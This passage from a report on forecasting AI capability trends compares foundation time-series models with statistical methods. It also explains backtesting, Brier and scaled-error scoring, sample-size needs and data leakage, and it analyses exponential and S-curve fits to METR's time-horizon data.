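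A method can make good point forecasts and still give poor ranges. Michael and colleagues forecast half an hour of road traffic second by second, and the coverage error they report for TimesFM implies that its 80% intervals contained only about 7% of the outcomes.

### What a strong trend does to the ranking

Capability trends rise steeply, so a forecaster needs to know how methods compare on series with a strong trend. The preprint *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (Cherif, 2026) tests this with six methods on 36 series from 19 public datasets, covering subjects such as finance, energy, weather and population. Each method forecast each series from eight starting dates, for a total of 288 forecasts per method and 1,728 overall.

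Cherif measures trend strength by first splitting each series into a smooth trend T_t, a repeating seasonal part, and a remainder R_t. Trend strength is then

F_T = max(0, 1 − Var(R_t) / Var(T_t + R_t)),

where Var is the variance. If the remainder accounts for nearly all the non-seasonal variation, F_T is near 0, and if the trend does, F_T is near 1. For example, 20 values that climb by one unit per step, with noise that has a standard deviation of one unit, have a trend strength of about 0.97. If they climb by a tenth of a unit per step, it is about 0.25. But 200 values with that same gentle climb and the same noise score 0.97 again, so the measure depends on the length of the record as well as on the slope.

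The table gives each method's mean absolute scaled error, which is its average absolute error divided by that of the seasonal naive method on the past data. This scaling means series with different units can be compared. Cherif calls a trend strong if F_T is above 0.816, the median of the 36 series. The last two columns give the forecast's slope divided by the true slope, from a separate experiment with artificial series whose true slope is known.

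| Method | All 36 series | Weak trend | Strong trend | Share of a linear slope | Share of an exponential slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt (small) | 1.187 | 0.982 | 1.393 | 0.796 | 0.359 |
| Chronos-T5 (small) | 1.256 | 1.052 | 1.459 | not given | not given |
| Theta | 1.337 | 1.183 | 1.491 | 0.655 | 0.670 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.439 | 1.134 | 1.744 | not given | not given |
| Exponential smoothing with a trend | 1.656 | 1.671 | 1.641 | 1.019 | 0.982 |
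| Drift | 2.159 | 2.267 | 2.052 | not given | not given |

(Theta is equivalent to simple exponential smoothing plus a drift. The drift method extends the average past slope from the last value.)

Chronos-Bolt had the lowest average error overall and in both the weakly and strongly trended halves. Its lead over exponential smoothing was statistically significant in the weakly trended half (p = 0.002) but not in the strongly trended one (p = 0.181). Results on the artificial series, which combine a seasonal pattern and noise with a flat, linear, flattening or exponential trend, suggest why. Chronos-Bolt projected only part of any rise. This helps when an apparent slope is just noise, which exponential smoothing tends to extend, but hurts when the rise is real and continues. On flattening trends, exponential smoothing overshot, projecting 1.341 times the true slope.

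The contrast between weak and strong trends is less certain than the two p-values suggest. Chronos-Bolt won on 14 of the 18 weakly trended series (78%) and 8 of the 18 strongly trended ones (44%). If trend strength made no difference, a gap this large would have a probability of about 9% by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small tables. Two datasets, GasRateCO2 and Taylor, also account for much of exponential smoothing's high average error on weak trends, with errors of 6.892 and 5.666. On the other six datasets below the dividing line, the average errors are about 1.11 for exponential smoothing and 0.95 for Chronos-Bolt.

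High trend strength also doesn't mean that a trend will continue. The exchange-rate data have a trend strength of 0.994 because exchange rates wander slowly enough to look like a smooth trend in hindsight, but no method got its error below 2.7 on them.

Even in this small collection of 19 datasets, each of the six methods had the lowest error at least once: Chronos-Bolt on nine datasets, Chronos-T5 on four, exponential smoothing and Theta on two each, and the two simplest methods on one each. Cherif tested a rule that chose a method by trend strength, using datasets held out from the rule's design. The rule did no better than using the foundation model throughout, so knowing that the best method varies may not help a forecaster choose one in advance.

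### Implications for steep AI series

If Chronos-Bolt performs on AI trends as it did on the artificial ones, it will underestimate growth for as long as the growth continues. Suppose a time horizon of 10 hours doubles every four months, reaching 80 hours after a year. A forecast that captured 0.359 of the true rise would reach only 35 hours. The forecaster can reduce this error by taking logarithms, which turn constant doubling into a straight line. A forecast that captured 0.796 of the three doublings would reach about 52 hours.

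Exponential smoothing also needs to be applied on the logarithmic scale, despite its score of 0.982 on exponential trends, because the version tested extends a straight line. In the example, the time horizon is growing by about 21 hours a year when the forecast is made, so a straight line in hours reaches only 31 hours. On the logarithmic scale, the method would give close to 80 hours. Cherif's artificial exponentials must have curved very gently over the 24 forecast steps, or a straight line couldn't have matched them so well.

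This is a reason to include a method that extends trends fully. It isn't evidence that such a method will forecast AI series best, because the test included no AI series, and a trend that has been steep for years can still flatten. The study has a single author and used only the small versions of Chronos. Cherif expects larger ones to behave the same way but hasn't checked. The comparison also left out auto-ARIMA and combinations, two of the hardest methods for a foundation model to beat. The finding may not carry over to other foundation models. TimesFM-3 removes a linear trend from strongly trending inputs before it processes them, and in one recent test on economic data its worst errors came from extending recent movements too far.

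### A simulation with TimesFM-3

That test is part of *Foundation or Formula?*, in which Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) compared TimesFM-3 with statistical methods on series they generated themselves, so that the model couldn't have seen them before. They generated 200 series for each of 36 scenarios, which combined nine kinds of process with four lengths of history (24, 48, 96 and 200 values). Every method forecast the next 12 values.

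TimesFM-3 had the lowest average error in 16 scenarios, Auto-ARIMA in 10, the seasonal naive method in 4, and Theta, exponential smoothing and a combination of three statistical methods in 2 each. The winner depended on the kind of series:

- On seasonal series with at least four complete cycles, Auto-ARIMA's error was 21–24% lower than TimesFM-3's for one of the two processes and 4–12% lower for the other.
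- With only two cycles, Auto-ARIMA and exponential smoothing almost always fell back on non-seasonal models and did badly, while the seasonal naive method did best.
- After a sudden jump in level, TimesFM-3 had a small advantage.
- On growth that follows an S-curve, the winner changed with the length of the history.
- On counts that are mostly zero, TimesFM-3 looked good on absolute error, but a forecast of zero every time did even better.

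The last result depends partly on how the forecasts are scored. About 70% of the values in those counts are zero, and absolute error favours forecasting the median, which is at or near zero. Under squared error, the average of the past counts beat TimesFM-3's usual forecast. The spread of past values was also slightly better at predicting the range of outcomes. Ebrahim and colleagues note that their counts are independent from one period to the next, which is the most favourable case for methods that rely on the past average.

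TimesFM-3 stands out mainly because its worst results are still fairly good. Its average error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method in the same scenario. The highest ratio was 2.22 for Auto-ARIMA, 3.00 for the combination, 3.50 for exponential smoothing, 4.69 for Theta and 5.65 for the seasonal naive method. Of the three claims about a universal method, these results bear on the claim that one method can be good enough everywhere, and TimesFM-3 comes closest to that. Being a foundation model isn't enough, since the highest ratios for four others ranged from 2.18 (TimesFM-2.5) to 3.06 (a larger version of Chronos-Bolt than the one Cherif tested).

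However, much of TimesFM-3's advantage in the worst case comes from seasonal series, and capability measures have no obvious yearly cycle. Without the scenarios that had just two cycles, Auto-ARIMA's worst figure drops to 1.62. Ebrahim and colleagues also chose this summary after seeing the results. When they varied the parameters of the processes at random, TimesFM-3's worst figure rose to about 1.5. It always occurred on S-curve growth with 96 values, and an S-curve is the expected shape for a benchmark score.

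The models' forecasts are worse at longer lead times. In one test, the S-curve had already levelled off near 200 when the forecast began. TimesFM-3 forecast a fall to 128 by step 48, Chronos-2 to 146 and TimesFM-2.5 to 98, but the series stayed near 200. Repeating the last value was far more accurate. A forecaster who gives these models a saturated benchmark could therefore get a forecast that AI systems' scores will fall sharply.

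On real data the differences are smaller. Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period after the documented end of TimesFM-3's training data. Auto-ARIMA had the lowest average error (0.540, against 0.607 for TimesFM-3), but the tests found a significant difference between TimesFM-3 and only one other method, the seasonal naive method, which it beat. On 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, TimesFM-3 did about as well as the entries that finished fifth to seventh in 2018, and worse than the top four.

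### Choosing a method from features of the series

If the best method depends on the kind of series, one could train a system to recognise the kind and choose a method accordingly. *Forecasting large collections of time series* (Li, Li and Kang, 2023) describes how such systems work. The designer splits each series in a large reference collection into an earlier and a later part, forecasts the later part with several methods, and records their errors. The designer also calculates features of each series, such as trend strength, seasonal strength and how similar successive values are, and trains an algorithm to link these features to each method's errors. The algorithm can then use the features of a new series alone to choose a method or set the weights of a combination.

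In 1992 Collopy and Armstrong did this by hand, with 99 rules based on 18 features. A more recent system, FFORMA, uses 42 features to weight nine methods. It came second in M4, and on the 1,000 series that Ebrahim and colleagues took from M4 it had the best score, ahead of every foundation model they tried. So features can be very useful when the reference collection is large and resembles the series to be forecast.

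Series features are much less useful for choosing a method when the reference series come from a different source than the series being forecast. Ebrahim and colleagues used the ten artificial series with the most similar features to predict how TimesFM-3 would do against Auto-ARIMA on each M4 series. The correlation between predictions and results was 0.06, and the predictions were no better than assuming the same ratio for every series. There is no large reference collection of AI series, so a forecaster would have to rely on a similar transfer from sales or electricity data. Li and colleagues add that features are hard to estimate from short histories and may change in future.

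Some features of AI series don't need estimating, such as the 100% limit on a test score or the fact that incident counts are whole numbers. These are a sounder basis for choosing methods than a trend strength calculated from 20 values.

### A shortlist for AI series

AI series are short and irregular, which rules out some methods that do well elsewhere. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, compared statistical and machine-learning methods on 90 series, gradually lengthening the history from 18 values to 1,000. The statistical methods ranked higher with histories of up to about 144 values. With longer histories, the machine-learning methods ranked higher at forecasting the next value but only matched the statistical methods at forecasting the next 18. A capability series with a few dozen points is far too short to train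 a neural network on.

Foundation models are already trained, so this objection doesn't apply to them. When Ebrahim and colleagues cut the M4 histories to the last 24 months, TimesFM-3 had an error of 1.046, against 1.096 for the statistical combination and 1.175 for Auto-ARIMA, although they didn't test whether the difference was significant. But foundation models, exponential smoothing and ARIMA normally need values at regular intervals, so the forecaster must first build a regular series, for example from the best time horizon at the end of each quarter. METR's record since 2019 would then have about 30 values, some of which would repeat the one before. The forecaster can fit a straight line or an S-curve using the original dates.

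The comparisons don't test every method needed to forecast AI trends. The list below also includes S-curves with a known ceiling, count regression and expert judgement because they use information that the general methods don't use.

| Method | Series to try it on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | All, as the baseline | Forecasts no growth |
| Straight line, with a stated starting date | Epoch's index; time horizons after taking logarithms, which makes it an exponential | Can't bend, and depends on the starting date |
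| Exponential smoothing, with a full trend and with one that fades | Open-ended measures and monthly incident totals | The full trend overshoots when growth slows |
| Auto-ARIMA | Any regular series with a few dozen values | Often picks poor settings from short histories |
| S-curve with a fixed ceiling | Benchmark scores | A wrong ceiling spoils the forecast |
| Count regression | Incident counts | Needs a usable measure of exposure |
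| One foundation model, such as TimesFM-3 or Chronos-2 | Any regular series, up to about 24 steps ahead | Nobody can inspect its reasons; may underestimate steep growth |
| Equal-weight average of the suitable methods above | All except rare severe events | One very bad member can spoil it |
| Expert judgement | All, and especially rare severe events | Few resolved forecasts to check it against |

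The shortlist leaves out Theta because exponential smoothing with a fading trend offers a similar compromise between a flat forecast and a full trend. Licences can also narrow the choice of foundation model. Google's terms allow only non-commercial use of TimesFM-3, while Chronos-2 has no such restriction.

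## Testing the shortlist on past data

A backtest shows how accurately each shortlisted method would have forecast if someone had used it earlier. A good fit to known data can't show this, because a curve with enough parameters will fit almost anything. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which argues that AI progress may be levelling off, lists this problem among its limitations. It tests its curves on the same data used to fit them, as METR's study does, but its curves have more parameters.

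### The procedure

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict METR's highest time horizon one year ahead. A backtest would go as follows.

1. Before running anything, write down the series and its version, the lead time, the loss and the methods. Here the lead time is four quarters, and the loss might be the error in doublings.
2. Cut the data at a past date, such as the end of 2022, and hide everything later.
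3. Fit every method to what remains. This includes any choice that the forecaster would normally make by looking at the data, such as where a straight line should start.
4. Forecast the end of 2023 and score each forecast against the outcome.
5. Move the cut forward by a quarter, refit and score again, until there are no more outcomes.
6. Run the last-value method through the same steps, and see which methods beat it.
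7. Count how often each method's prediction intervals contained the outcome.

The refitting in step 3 is easy to skip. If somebody estimates an S-curve's ceiling from all the data up to 2026 and then tests the curve on 2023, the curve has already been fitted to the data it is supposed to predict. Similarly, an expert asked in 2026 to forecast 2023 already knows what happened, so a fair test of expert judgement has to use forecasts recorded at the time.

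*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) lists a backtest protocol of this kind, fixed in advance, among the things a defensible AI forecast must contain.

### Scoring the forecasts

The scaled error that Cherif used divides a method's error by that of the seasonal naive method on the past data. For a series with no seasonal pattern, the last-value method, forecasting one step ahead, takes the seasonal naive method's place:

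scaled error = (average of |outcome − forecast|) / (average of |y_t − y_(t−1)| in the past data).

Suppose a time horizon has grown by half a doubling every quarter, and a method's forecasts for the next four quarters miss by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 doublings. The average miss is 0.25 doublings. Dividing that by the usual quarterly growth of 0.5 doublings gives a scaled error of 0.5.

A method can have a scaled error above 1 and still beat the last-value method. If a series keeps growing by half a doubling per quarter, the last-value method misses the next four quarters by 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 doublings, which gives it a scaled error of 2.5. On a steep series, the forecaster should compare each method's score with the last-value method's score at the same lead times, rather than with 1.

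For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a benchmark score will pass 80% by December, the usual loss is the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the answer is yes and 0.49 if it is no. Lower is better, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25, as in the oatmeal example. (Some studies add up the squared differences for every possible answer, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) the scale therefore runs from 0 to 2.)

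The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The term p(1 − p) depends only on the question, so a forecaster who picks easy questions can get a good score without any skill. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) deals with this by comparing each score with the average on the same question. In a backtest it's simpler to make every method answer every question.

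Interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals, is hard to judge from small samples. Even if a method's 90% intervals are perfectly calibrated, there is a 13% chance that they will contain 16 or fewer of 20 independent outcomes. Coverage can also be high because the intervals are too wide to be useful. An interval score corrects for this by adding the interval's width to a penalty for any outcome that falls outside it, so lower scores are better.

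Average coverage can also hide large differences between scenarios. In simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, the 80% intervals from TimesFM-3 contained about 81% of outcomes overall, but coverage in individual scenarios ranged from 58% to 92%. Anyone forecasting AI trends should therefore report coverage separately for open-ended measures, benchmark scores and incident counts.

### How the evaluator's choices can decide the winner

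Two people can follow this procedure carefully and choose different methods. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) shows this with data from Field Nation, a marketplace where businesses hire technicians for on-site work. Both authors work for the company. They compared 25 methods, including six foundation models, for forecasting the monthly value of completed work, using records from January 2021 to July 2026.

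The company's existing baseline takes the value from the same month last year and adjusts it for recent momentum. It ranked 2nd of 19 methods when Islam and Mohammed scored forecasts of the market total, and no method was significantly better. On forecasts for 1,887 individual customers, it ranked 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better.

Those two comparisons also differed in their methods, dates and error measures, so Islam and Mohammed repeated them with the same 19 methods and eight cut-off dates for both. The baseline still ranked 2nd on the total, and it ranked 17th on individual customers. Changing the error measure on the total moved it only from 2nd to 1st.

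They then ran a similar baseline on the M5 competition's sales data, added up into months, and on Australian tourism data.

| Data and methods | Baseline's rank on the total | Baseline's rank on individual series |
|---|---|---|
| Field Nation, all available methods | 2nd of 19 | 23rd of 25 |
| Field Nation, same methods and dates | 2nd of 19 | 17th of 19 |
| M5, simple methods | 1st of 7 | 7th of 7 |
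| M5, with five foundation models added | 2nd of 12 | 12th of 12 |
| Australian tourism, simple methods | 1st of 7 | 7th of 7 |

This is because customers' ups and downs largely cancel in the total. In a typical month the market total moves by 7% of its average level, while the median customer moves by 32%. A simple seasonal rule therefore forecasts the total well, but for an individual customer it repeats every unusual month from the previous year. The individual tourism series are already smooth, and only one of the six rival methods was significantly better than the baseline on them, compared with all six on the individual M5 series.

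The test on the market total found no significant differences between the methods, but this is weak evidence that they are equally good. That test used 126 forecast errors, while the test on individual customers used 66,068, so the smaller test could have missed a difference that the larger one would detect.

AI forecasters also have to choose whether to test methods on the Epoch index or the 41 benchmarks behind it, and on all incidents together or each type separately. The reversal may be weaker for benchmarks, because a better model tends to raise many scores at once and movements in the same direction don't cancel. Still, the method that best forecasts the index may not forecast a single benchmark well.

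Scoring intervals instead of point forecasts also changed the ranking of methods at Field Nation. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.39 overall and 0.02 for customers who order only occasionally. This may be specific to the company, since the correlation on M5 was 0.89. In both datasets, the 95% intervals contained too few outcomes, especially when demand was irregular. Field Nation's intervals contained 92% of outcomes for customers with steady demand, but only about 74% for those with irregular demand. On M5, coverage ranged from 86% for items with steady demand to 68% for those with the most erratic demand.

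The choice of test series gives an evaluator still more freedom. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Roque and colleagues that an evaluator could make 46% of the methods tested look like the best by hand-picking four datasets. This is why the evaluator writes down the series in step 1.

### What choosing a method is worth

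If the best method varies between customers, a company might gain by choosing one for each. Field Nation's rule tests every method on a customer's earlier cut-off dates, discards methods with too few results or too much bias, and averages the forecasts of the best three. Islam and Mohammed replayed this rule using only the data available at each date, then compared it with always using the baseline and with choosing the single best method in hindsight.

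Using squared errors, the scaled error was 0.946 for doing nothing, 0.724 for the rule and 0.540 for hindsight. The rule therefore closed (0.946 − 0.724)/(0.946 − 0.540), or about 55%, of the gap between doing nothing and hindsight. Using absolute errors, it closed 49%. On M5, a replayed selection rule closed 64.7%.

At Field Nation, replacing a poor baseline with one good method achieved nearly as much as selecting a method for each customer. Always using DeepAR, a neural network trained on all the customers together, closed 52% of the gap, and another single method closed 54%. Both figures are slightly too high, because picking the winner of the full comparison uses some hindsight. The result gives some support for using one method throughout, at least on many series of the same kind.

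Islam and Mohammed evaluated their employer's rule on private data, so outsiders can't check the 55%. They did release their code, and anybody can repeat the M5 test. They also report a mistake that had reversed their result. The rule first seemed much worse than doing nothing, because they had divided its errors by the reference method's average absolute error and the other methods' errors by the root mean squared error. The average absolute error is smaller, so dividing by it made the rule's errors look larger. A forecaster who compares a combination with single methods could easily make the same mistake.

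### How many outcomes a backtest needs

Forecasters of frontier AI have far fewer outcomes to test methods on than Field Nation, which had thousands of customers. A method can score best in a short backtest by luck.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two language models on the same questions, and it works equally well for two forecasting methods on the same outcomes. For each outcome, subtract one method's loss from the other's. Let δ be the average difference that the forecaster wants to detect, and *s* the standard deviation of the differences. The number of independent outcomes needed is

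n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ².

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ if it exists.

Suppose the errors are in doublings and *s* is 0.5. If one method is better by 0.25 doublings on average, which is half a standard deviation, the forecaster needs 7.84/0.5², or about 31 outcomes, to detect the difference. If it is better by 0.1 doublings, a fifth of a standard deviation, the forecaster needs 7.84/0.2², or about 196. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) reports almost the same figure for a forecasting tournament, where 202 questions gave 80% power to detect a difference of 0.198 standard deviations.

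Comparing probability forecasters also takes many questions. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) considers two forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by about 0.1. Over 100 questions, a difference of up to 0.02 in their average Brier scores could plausibly be luck. The paper's author once won a tournament by 0.002. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasters, estimates that detecting an edge of 0.02 over market prices takes about 50 rounds of seven questions, and that detecting an edge of 0.01 takes four times as many.

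If frontier AI yielded four independent results a year, a forecaster would wait about 8 years for 31 outcomes and 49 years for 196. Moving the cut-off date forward by a quarter each time doesn't solve this, because two one-year forecasts made three months apart share nine months of progress. METR's series starts in 2019, so it contains about six one-year forecasts that don't overlap, and the earliest would have almost no earlier data to draw on. A three-year backtest of yearly incident totals has three outcomes.

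Testing on many benchmarks at once produces more results, but they aren't independent, since one strong model can raise dozens of scores in the same month. Miller shows that in a reading test where several questions shared each passage, treating the questions as independent understated the uncertainty by a factor of about three. A tester would need about nine times as many questions to make up for that. Many AI results also share a source. Of the 71 quantitative results Costa collected in an audit of the public record, 73% came from METR's time-horizon programme, so a flaw in its tasks could affect most of them together.

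Backtests can still detect large differences between methods despite these problems. When Islam and Mohammed averaged all the customers' errors within each calendar month, leaving only 25 numbers, the 19 methods that had beaten the baseline still beat it significantly. By Miller's formula, detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes only about eight outcomes, although the formula is rough for samples that small. A backtest on AI data can therefore rule out methods that fail badly, such as a straight line that runs past 100% on a test. It usually can't rank the methods that remain, so a narrow win shouldn't be treated as decisive.

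For rare severe events, the forecaster should calculate in advance whether a test could tell the methods apart, as *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends. Suppose one method gives a catastrophe a 1% chance each year and another gives it 2%. Twenty years without a catastrophe would have a probability of 82% under the first forecast and 67% under the second, so that record would favour the first by odds of only about 1.2 to 1.

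### Test data that a foundation model has already seen

Overlap between training and test data inflates a foundation model's score and is hard to avoid. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets used to train or test 22 foundation models and found that only 6% had never been used to train any of them. The same data often appear under several names, which makes overlap hard to spot.

The makers of the GIFT-Eval benchmark compared two versions of a foundation model called Moirai. One version's training data included 0.1% of the test data, and the other's had no overlap with it. The version with the leak had an average percentage error 8 points lower on short forecasts and 29 points lower on long ones. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the two training sets, but the largest models gained most from the leak, as one would expect if they were memorising.

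A model can also benefit from training on series that only resemble the test series, if they cover the test period. In an experiment in Madrid, researchers trained a model on bus, train and road traffic, then used it to forecast metro ridership, which was not in the training data. The average error was 248 when the training series extended into the test period, compared with 439 when they ended before it. Meyer and colleagues found a smaller effect with share prices. A model trained on seven other stock indices through the 2020 crash had a 12% lower error on the S&P 500 during the crash, but no advantage afterwards.

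They conclude that every test outcome should be later than all the training data of the models being compared. This rules out most of the record for AI series. TimesFM-3's documented training data include Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, which cover the launch of ChatGPT and the surge of interest in AI that followed. If a forecaster cuts an incident series at the end of 2021 and uses TimesFM-3 to continue it, the model may already have learned about that surge from related series. A clean test would have to begin after November 2023, which leaves less than three years of outcomes.

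### Scores that changed after the forecast date

Revisions to AI scores create another leak, which can affect every method on the shortlist. A table downloaded in 2026 shows past results after corrections and changes of task, so its numbers differ from those a forecaster would have had in 2024. METR's revisions, for example, changed the growth rate as well as individual values. Costa compared the seven models that have a time horizon in both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's measure. Each doubling in the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings in the new one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. At that rate, three doublings in the old data would become about 3.6 in the new, though the exact figure is uncertain with only seven models.

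The Epoch index has the same problem. A model's score depends on estimates of how hard each benchmark is, and newer models' results affect those estimates. A backtest that uses today's index for 2023 therefore gives each method a little information from later years. Incident databases add late reports to earlier months, so a backtest on today's counts uses a more complete record than anyone had at the time.

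To avoid this leak, the forecaster needs dated copies of each series, so that a test starting from the end of 2024 uses the numbers as they stood then. The forecaster should also specify in the plan which version will supply the outcome, such as the first value published or the value in a named release. If no old copies survive, the forecaster can still test on revised data, but this measures how well a method continues the revised series, which may be easier than forecasting was at the time.

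## Extrapolating a capability measure that has no ceiling

METR's time horizon has no known limit, so any sign of a slowdown has to come from the past measurements. METR fits an exponential to them, but three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to much of the same data and found that the fastest growth was already over.

### How METR fits its trend

METR takes the models that set a record and fits a straight line to the logarithms of their time horizons:

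log₂ h = a + b × d,

where h is the time horizon and d is the release date in days. The slope b is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b. Fithian notes that release dates play no part in estimating the time horizons themselves, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding and the measurement doesn't build it in.

The doubling time depends on the set of tasks as well as on the starting date, as METR's January 2026 figures show:

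| Models since | With the 170 old tasks | With the 228 new tasks | Yearly growth at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

(METR didn't re-estimate any model from before 2023, so the figure of 196.5 days joins new values to old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.)

Starting the fit later gives more weight to current conditions but leaves fewer data points. The new-task fit since 2023 uses 11 record-setting models, and METR's interval for its doubling time is 107 to 161 days.

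Whether to trust the fastest rate depends on why growth sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, estimates growth at about 3 times a year before 2024 and about 10 times a year since. It links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training uses a sizeable fraction of computing budgets.

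The unit of measurement may also explain part of the change. In 2024 the best models crossed the easy stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. The time horizon on the new tasks rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, in May 2024, to about 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, doubling about every 80 days. Over the next nine months, it rose from 60 minutes to 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every 113 days. The comparison is rough because it uses only two pairs of models, but it suggests that growth outside the easy stretch was slower than the fit since 2024 implies, and still much faster than the fit since 2019.

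The slope of the trend line is more reliable than any single time horizon. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every time horizon would be twice as long as it should be, which would raise the line without changing its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to include uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

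However, an error that grows with task length would change the slope. METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relies on estimates for the rest. A METR researcher has pointed out that a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 73 days later. METR's January figure for the older model was 320 minutes. A forecaster who extended it at the rate since 2024 would have calculated

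320 × 2^(73 / 88.6) ≈ 566 minutes.

METR's figure for Opus 4.6 was 719 minutes, or about 12 hours. When METR used only its private tasks, whose text it hasn't published, the figure was 431 minutes.

| Rule | Forecast | Miss if the outcome is 719 | Miss if the outcome is 431 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 320 minutes | 1.17 doublings too low | 0.43 too low |
| Rate since 2019 | 414 minutes | 0.80 too low | 0.06 too low |
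| Rate since 2023 | 471 minutes | 0.61 too low | 0.13 too high |
| Rate since 2024 | 566 minutes | 0.34 too low | 0.39 too high |

The fastest of the three rates comes closest when all the tasks are included, but the slowest is almost exactly right on the private tasks alone. Leaving out the public tasks changes most other models' time horizons by only 5–10%, so the starting value would hardly move. Almost all of the gap between 719 and 431 comes from a few public AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5, so a handful of tasks can decide which starting date looks best. On one of these tasks, Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 always succeeded. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR regards the high scores as legitimate.

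The March 2026 correction makes the comparison less exact. Until then, METR's software had penalised steep success curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task, so the estimated time horizon was too long. The correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. It is included in the 719 minutes but not in Opus 4.5's starting value of 320 minutes. If it lowered that value by the full 20%, to 256 minutes, the three exponential forecasts would be 331, 377 and 453 minutes, all further from 719.

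The intervals are too wide for this one comparison to rank the three rates. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which includes the figure for Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 hours (318 minutes) to 66 hours, so even the last-value forecast falls just inside it. Opus 4.6 is still very probably better than Opus 4.5, because errors partly cancel when METR runs two models on the same tasks.

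### An S-curve through the same record

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which appeared in February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani used 15 record-setting models from METR's older data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They fitted the curve

h = γ σ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where σ is the S-shaped function from the equation for benchmark scores, and γ, δ₁ and δ₂ are numbers chosen to match the data. The time horizon gains the most minutes per day at the inflection point, where δ₁d + δ₂ is zero. They estimated that this happened on 6 June 2025.

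The paper doesn't give the curve's ceiling, but we can make a rough estimate from the inflection date. As σ approaches 1, h approaches its ceiling, γ. At the inflection σ is 1/2, so h is half the ceiling. On the old tasks, METR had measured three models released around June 2025: Claude Opus 4 at 86 minutes, o3 at 94 and Grok 4 at 109. Doubling these gives a ceiling of about 170 to 220 minutes, or roughly three to three and a half hours.

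METR had already measured a model above that level. It added Claude Opus 4.5 to its tracking page on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, with a value of 289 minutes on the old tasks. The data for the S-curve stop one model earlier. The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so that measurement alone couldn't rule out the ceiling. Opus 4.6, which METR added on 20 February, eleven days after the preprint's date, provided stronger evidence. METR measured it on the new tasks, which raised the values of recent models by 7% to 55%. Even a ceiling 55% higher would be only about 340 minutes, less than half the 719 minutes measured for Opus 4.6 and well below the 431 minutes from private tasks alone.

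Yet by one measure, the S-curve had fitted the older data far better than METR's exponential. Its average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's curve, so it typically missed by about 5 minutes and METR's by about 18. Ge and colleagues warn that these numbers aren't directly comparable, because they fitted their curve to minutes while METR fitted a line to the logarithms of minutes.

Two misses show how much this matters. An S-curve with a ceiling of 200 minutes and an inflection on 6 June 2025 matches GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's value of 173 minutes, but it gives about one second for GPT-4's release date in March 2023, whereas METR measured 5.4 minutes for GPT-4. A second curve, an exponential, matches GPT-4's value but gives 113 minutes instead of 173 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

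| Miss | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve on GPT-4: 1 second instead of 5.4 minutes | 29 | 63 |
| Exponential on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 113 minutes instead of 173 | 3,600 | 0.4 |

Fitting a curve by its error in minutes gives almost all the weight to the newest models, so it favours any curve that bends to match them. If error is measured in doublings instead, a factor of two counts equally at every level, which favours a curve that follows the whole record. METR's measurements are typically uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, which is a good reason to prefer doublings. By that standard, an error of 60 minutes on the newest model is well within the noise, while putting GPT-4 at one second is far outside it. Using doublings also lets GPT-2 influence a forecast for 2027, but a forecaster who finds that unreasonable can leave out the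 early models and still measure error in doublings.

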